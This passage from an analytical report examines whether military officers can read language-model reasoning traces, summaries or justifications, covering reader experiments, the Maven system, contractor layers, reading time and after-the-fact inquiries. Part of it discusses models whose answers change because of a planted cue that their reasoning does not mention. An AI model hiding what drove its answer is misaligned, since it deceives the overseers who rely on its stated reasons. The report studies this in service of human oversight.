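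An operator who has the trace could try having a summarizer collect the points for and against the rating from the trace. The doubts would then be ones the model had written down, including its provisional verdict of "undetermined". *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* tests a related idea in fact-checking by comparing explanations of a model's verdict with explanations of why the model is uncertain about it.

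### Who the readers were

Biswas and Lin (2026), in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, analysed 489,283 exchanges from two collections of real chatbot conversations. When an answer contained something checkable and the user engaged with it, the user asked for support or disputed the answer 28.7% of the time. Reasoning text alongside the answer was associated with relatively more disputes in one collection and relatively more requests for support in the other. The collections cover different chatbots and users, and the records don't show whether anyone read the reasoning text or whether the users who objected were right.

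We can learn more about cause and effect from the experiments, but their participants had little in common with the staff who would use a military tool.

| Experiment | Readers | Text they read |
|---|---|---|
| Levy and colleagues | 80 graduates recruited online | Raw traces |
| Palod and colleagues | 125 high-school graduates | Raw traces, summaries, one-sided and two-sided explanations |
| Felder and colleagues | 18 people from a university mailing list | Raw traces, as plain text and in visual layouts |
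| Chen and colleagues | 752 people recruited online | Reasoning rewritten from a model's output |
| Park and colleagues | 800 online workers | Step-by-step explanations, some with planted errors |
| Lim and colleagues | 50 people recruited in university classes | Short worked solutions, some with planted errors |

None of these experiments tested commanders, military staff or intelligence analysts. Chen and colleagues suggest that experts might rely on the AI less than their participants did, because they are confident in their own knowledge, or more, because its reasoning uses the authoritative language of their field. The rail-yard justification uses such language, including "heavy four-axle flatbed" and "known military depot".

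The experiments also didn't test the failure that matters most in the rail-yard case, where a cue changes the answer and the text doesn't mention it. Researchers could test this using material from the planted-cue experiments, whose designers know which answers the cue changed. They could give one group of readers the trace, another a summary and a third the justification, and ask each reader what the answer was based on and whether they would accept it. A fourth group could see the justification beside the answer the model gives without the cue. If that group did best, an operator would have good reason to pay for second runs before paying for better explanations.

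The reveal rate would limit how well the first three groups could do by finding the cue in the text. Their results would show how many of the mentions in a long trace people miss, and so how much of the trace's advantage over a short summary remains for human readers.

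## What is known about military use

Military staff already use language models on a large scale, but the experiments on readers did not include them. Officials and journalists have named many of the companies involved but disagree about what the models do. They have said almost nothing about whether an officer sees a trace, a summary, a justification or only a result.

### The Maven Smart System

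The best-documented case is the Maven Smart System, a targeting and intelligence platform that the data company Palantir builds for the US military. As of September, more than 100,000 personnel were using it, according to *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026). The most detailed public description is *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. It describes a map that combines drone video, satellite images and many other feeds. Computer-vision models put a yellow box around possible targets. When the user selects one, an algorithm proposes and ranks the forces that could strike it, and the user can compare them by time to strike, distance and fuel.

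Those features don't require a language model. Features that require one run through Palantir's Artificial Intelligence Platform, where users can ask about documents they have uploaded or question assistants with access to military data. In a 2023 demonstration of planned features, an analyst typed questions about the battlefield, and the system returned information and proposed courses of action. CSIS mentions no display of a reasoning trace or summary, and it doesn't say whether the assistants give reasons for their proposals. Anthropic's Claude supplied the language-model features until 2026, but CSIS doesn't say which version was used or whether it was set to reason before answering, so there may have been no trace to show.

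Accounts of Claude's role differ. The News' *Anthropic’s AI tool Claude central to US campaign in Iran* (2026) cites a Washington Post report that Maven, with Claude embedded in it, helped with real-time targeting and target prioritisation. The Decoder, citing the same newspaper, adds that the system suggested hundreds of targets and gave their coordinates. Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* (2026) argues that Claude was an add-on that coordinated Maven's other modules and made them easier to use, and that it did not directly recommend targets.

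Both accounts could be right, because the Post's details are about Maven as a whole. If an older algorithm ranked the targets and Claude only helped users query the list, no language model's trace would explain the ranking. *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, concludes that the degree of human oversight over these functions in Iran remains unclear.

The Pentagon has since dropped Claude. Anthropic wanted its contract to rule out mass surveillance of US citizens and fully autonomous weapons. The department insisted on all lawful uses and designated the company a supply-chain risk. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) quotes Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, as saying in September that Maven had moved to other models "months ago" and that about 90% of the whole transition was complete.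 But *Anthropic в чёрном списке, однако всё ещё на посту* (hronika.info, 2026) cites BBC sources as saying that Claude was still analysing data around the end of that month. The two accounts conflict if this analysis ran in Maven, but not if it was part of the remaining 10%.

Michael also said that Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT much better than Claude and found xAI's Grok "way faster than both of them". He did not mention how much of their reasoning the models show. Popularity is a poor guide to how much they show, since readers in the experiments often preferred texts from which they learned little.

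### Other deployments

The US military's general-purpose AI portal, GenAI.mil, first offered Google's Gemini. Vincent (2026) reports in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* that Grok and ChatGPT were added on 31 August. ChatGPT is approved there for unclassified work, so the portal's very large number of users is not evidence of use in targeting.

*Classified Networks AI Agreements*, published by the War Department (the administration's name for the Defense Department) in May 2026, announced deals with eight companies for classified work. The companies are the AI developers OpenAI, Google, Reflection and SpaceX (through xAI), the chipmaker NVIDIA, and the cloud providers Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle. In the announcement, the department promises to "augment warfighter decision-making" but does not name any models or tasks.

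NATO has its own version of Maven. *NATO acquires AI-enabled warfighting system* (2025), a notice from the alliance's communications agency (NCIA), lists large language models among the system's components and targeting and planning among its uses, but doesn't name the models.

| Deployment | Language models reported | Reported use | What the cited descriptions say about the display |
|---|---|---|---|
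| Maven, United States | Claude until 2026; ChatGPT and Grok since | Intelligence analysis and targeting support | Map, boxed detections, ranked strike options, assistants; no trace or summary mentioned |
| Palantir system used in capturing Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro | Claude | Not specified | Nothing |
| GenAI.mil | Gemini, ChatGPT, Grok | Unclassified work | Nothing about reasoning |
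| Classified-network agreements | Companies named, models not named | Decision support in general terms | Nothing |
| Maven, NATO | Not named | Intelligence, targeting and planning | Customisable interface; nothing about reasoning |

These gaps don't show that officers see no reasoning. A classified system could display full traces without anyone outside knowing.

In a July letter to the defense secretary, Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) asked which AI tools the department uses in selecting targets, how it checks the accuracy of their output, and how it compares models from different companies. Full answers to these questions might still leave out what the operator reads.

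### Layers between the model and the officer

Palantir's chief executive, Alex Karp, told Fortune (2026), "It's our stack that runs the LLMs" (large language models). In such an arrangement, the AI company's service returns an answer, perhaps with a summary, and the contractor's software determines what to store, shorten and display.

Suppose the rail-yard tool is part of a platform like this. The AI company's summarizer turns the trace into a paragraph, and the contractor uses another model to condense it into one line beside the truck on the map. In the earlier invented figures, 48 traces mentioned the note but only 20 summaries did. If the contractor's model keeps the same share of those mentions, the officer will see the note mentioned in about 8 cases. It isn't clear from the descriptions of Maven whether it condenses text in this way.

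The contractor also has the input file, so its software could instead run the model with and without the note and flag any rating that changes.

Breaking Defense (2025) reports that users of NATO's Maven can customise their interface and add analytical tools from other companies, so two officers looking at the same underlying data could read different accounts of the same recommendation.

Staff procedures add more layers. Defense One reports the journalist Shashank Joshi's description of the US targeting process. Intelligence staff build a database of thousands of possible targets, a specialist matches targets with weapons, a lawyer advises the commander on the consequences, and planners turn the result into orders. If the rail-yard rating entered that database as "probable military transport", the analyst might have read the summary, while the lawyer and the commander saw only those three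 words.

Some of the people who relay a model's output to a commander use language models too. One official told Vincent that staff must run a product through AI at least once before bringing it into the official's office. A model could therefore summarize information, an analyst could write an account of that summary, and another model could rewrite the account before it reaches a commander.

### What different access would change

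If the department ran an open-weight model on its own classified servers, it would have every trace in plain text. The May agreements might allow this, since NVIDIA publishes open-weight models, but the announcement doesn't specify what each company will supply. According to CSIS, Palantir says its software works with many models. But a contractor's interface could still hide the trace from the officer, and the department would have to accept any difference in capability between the open-weight model and the best closed ones.

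The alternative is to negotiate with a company that normally withholds its traces. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) shows that a military customer can get special terms. The models run only in the cloud, OpenAI operates its own safety systems around them, and OpenAI engineers with security clearances work with the government. The contract language OpenAI published also bars the system from taking over high-stakes decisions that require a human decision-maker's approval, but it doesn't specify what that person must be able to read. OpenAI's account of the deal doesn't mention reasoning traces.

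A buyer could ask for plain-text traces for its own reviewers, or for the right to have a particular trace decrypted on request. The risk of copying is a weak reason to refuse a buyer like this, though a company might still refuse to protect its own safety monitoring.

### Reading time before a decision

Access helps only if the officer has time to read. The rail-yard trace shown earlier is about 100 words, but a real one might run to 10,000 tokens, or roughly 7,500 words. The table is based on a reading speed of 240 words a minute, a summary one fifth as long as the trace, and a justification of 150 words.

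| Text | Words | Time for one rating | Time for 1,000 ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trace | 7,500 | 31 minutes | 521 hours |
| Summary | 1,500 | 6 minutes | 104 hours |
| Justification | 150 | 38 seconds | 10 hours |

The last column uses 1,000 because CSIS reports that US forces used Maven to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war in Iran. If each target had come with a trace this long, 22 people would have had to read nonstop for those 24 hours. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, an army targeting cell that used Maven had about 20 people. This comparison only gives a sense of scale, since none of these accounts describes a language model writing out reasons for each target.

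Planners also choose many targets long before a war, when they have half an hour for each. The problem is worst for targets that appear during the fighting. Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands US forces in the Middle East, has said that AI lets his planners do hours or days of work in seconds. *Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options 'within seconds'* (Tucker, 2026) describes a tool with a similar aim. An officer with one minute can read a whole justification or about 3% of the trace, and the sentence about the analyst's note could be anywhere in the trace.

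Current rules may not specify how long a review should take. The directive that Warren cites requires weapon systems to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and she asks how the department decides what is appropriate. In September, witnesses told Congress that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over AI-enabled decisions (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

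It might be realistic to show every officer a short text about the most likely problems, such as earlier human verdicts in the file, and to reserve the full trace for close decisions and those where a mistake would cause severe harm. Nobody has published a test of this arrangement with military staff.

### Experiments on AI advice in national security

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn tested how 9,000 adults in nine countries responded to advice on a military task. Participants identified military aircraft as their own side's or an adversary's, and could change their answer after receiving advice. Some were told that the advice came from a human analyst and others that it came from an AI, and the researchers varied how competent they made the adviser sound.

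People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those with a little more knowledge tended to rely on it too much (automation bias), and this tendency levelled off among the most knowledgeable. The difficulty of the task and the description of the adviser's competence also affected the results. A short training course might therefore make some officers more likely to accept a wrong rating, although the experiment compared people with different backgrounds and did not train anyone.

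The task is similar to the rail-yard reviewer's, since both involve classifying a vehicle from an image with a machine's help. But the participants were members of the public, and they saw only a recommendation, as some officers may. The experiment therefore can't show whether a trace, a summary or a justification would have made the participants more careful.

### Investigating a decision afterwards

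Half an hour is a long time to spend reading a trace during an operation, but not during an inquiry. Investigators could read a stored trace in full, compare it with what the officer saw, and rerun the model with parts of the input removed. Traces may therefore be worth keeping even if they are impractical to read before each decision.

The strike on a girls' school in Minab, Iran, shows both the value and the limits of such a record. Defense One reports that the strike killed 175 people. A preliminary Pentagon investigation found that the building had once belonged to a neighbouring military base and was fenced off between 2013 and 2016. The Defense Intelligence Agency apparently missed the change, so the school remained a target. RUSI regards this as a human error, but thinks AI tools were almost certainly involved at some stage.

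Neither account blames a language model's reasoning. But an outdated database entry resembles the analyst's unexplained note, because both are old human judgements that later users take on trust. If a model had recommended the building because of the entry, a good trace would have shown this, but investigators would still have had to look at recent images to learn that the entry was wrong.

A useful record would give investigators the trace, the input as it was at the time, the exact version of the model and the text that the officer saw. They would need a copy of the input because live feeds change constantly, and Maven's deployment in the Middle East drew on 179 data sources in 2024.

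If a closed model's trace arrives encrypted, as it does with several companies' standard services, the military may have the file but need the company to decrypt it. On a classified network, that could require company staff with security clearances. OpenAI has such staff, but its published terms don't cover who stores the traces, for how long, or whether an investigator can demand to see them.

The department's break with Anthropic shows how this could go wrong. No public account confirms that Maven's logs from the Iran campaign contain encrypted traces from Claude, but if they do, investigators might need help from a company that the department is fighting in court. They would also have trouble rerunning the model with and without a suspect piece of information, because the department has removed Claude from its systems. To avoid these problems, a buyer has to settle storage, decryption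 and continued access to old model versions in the purchase contract.
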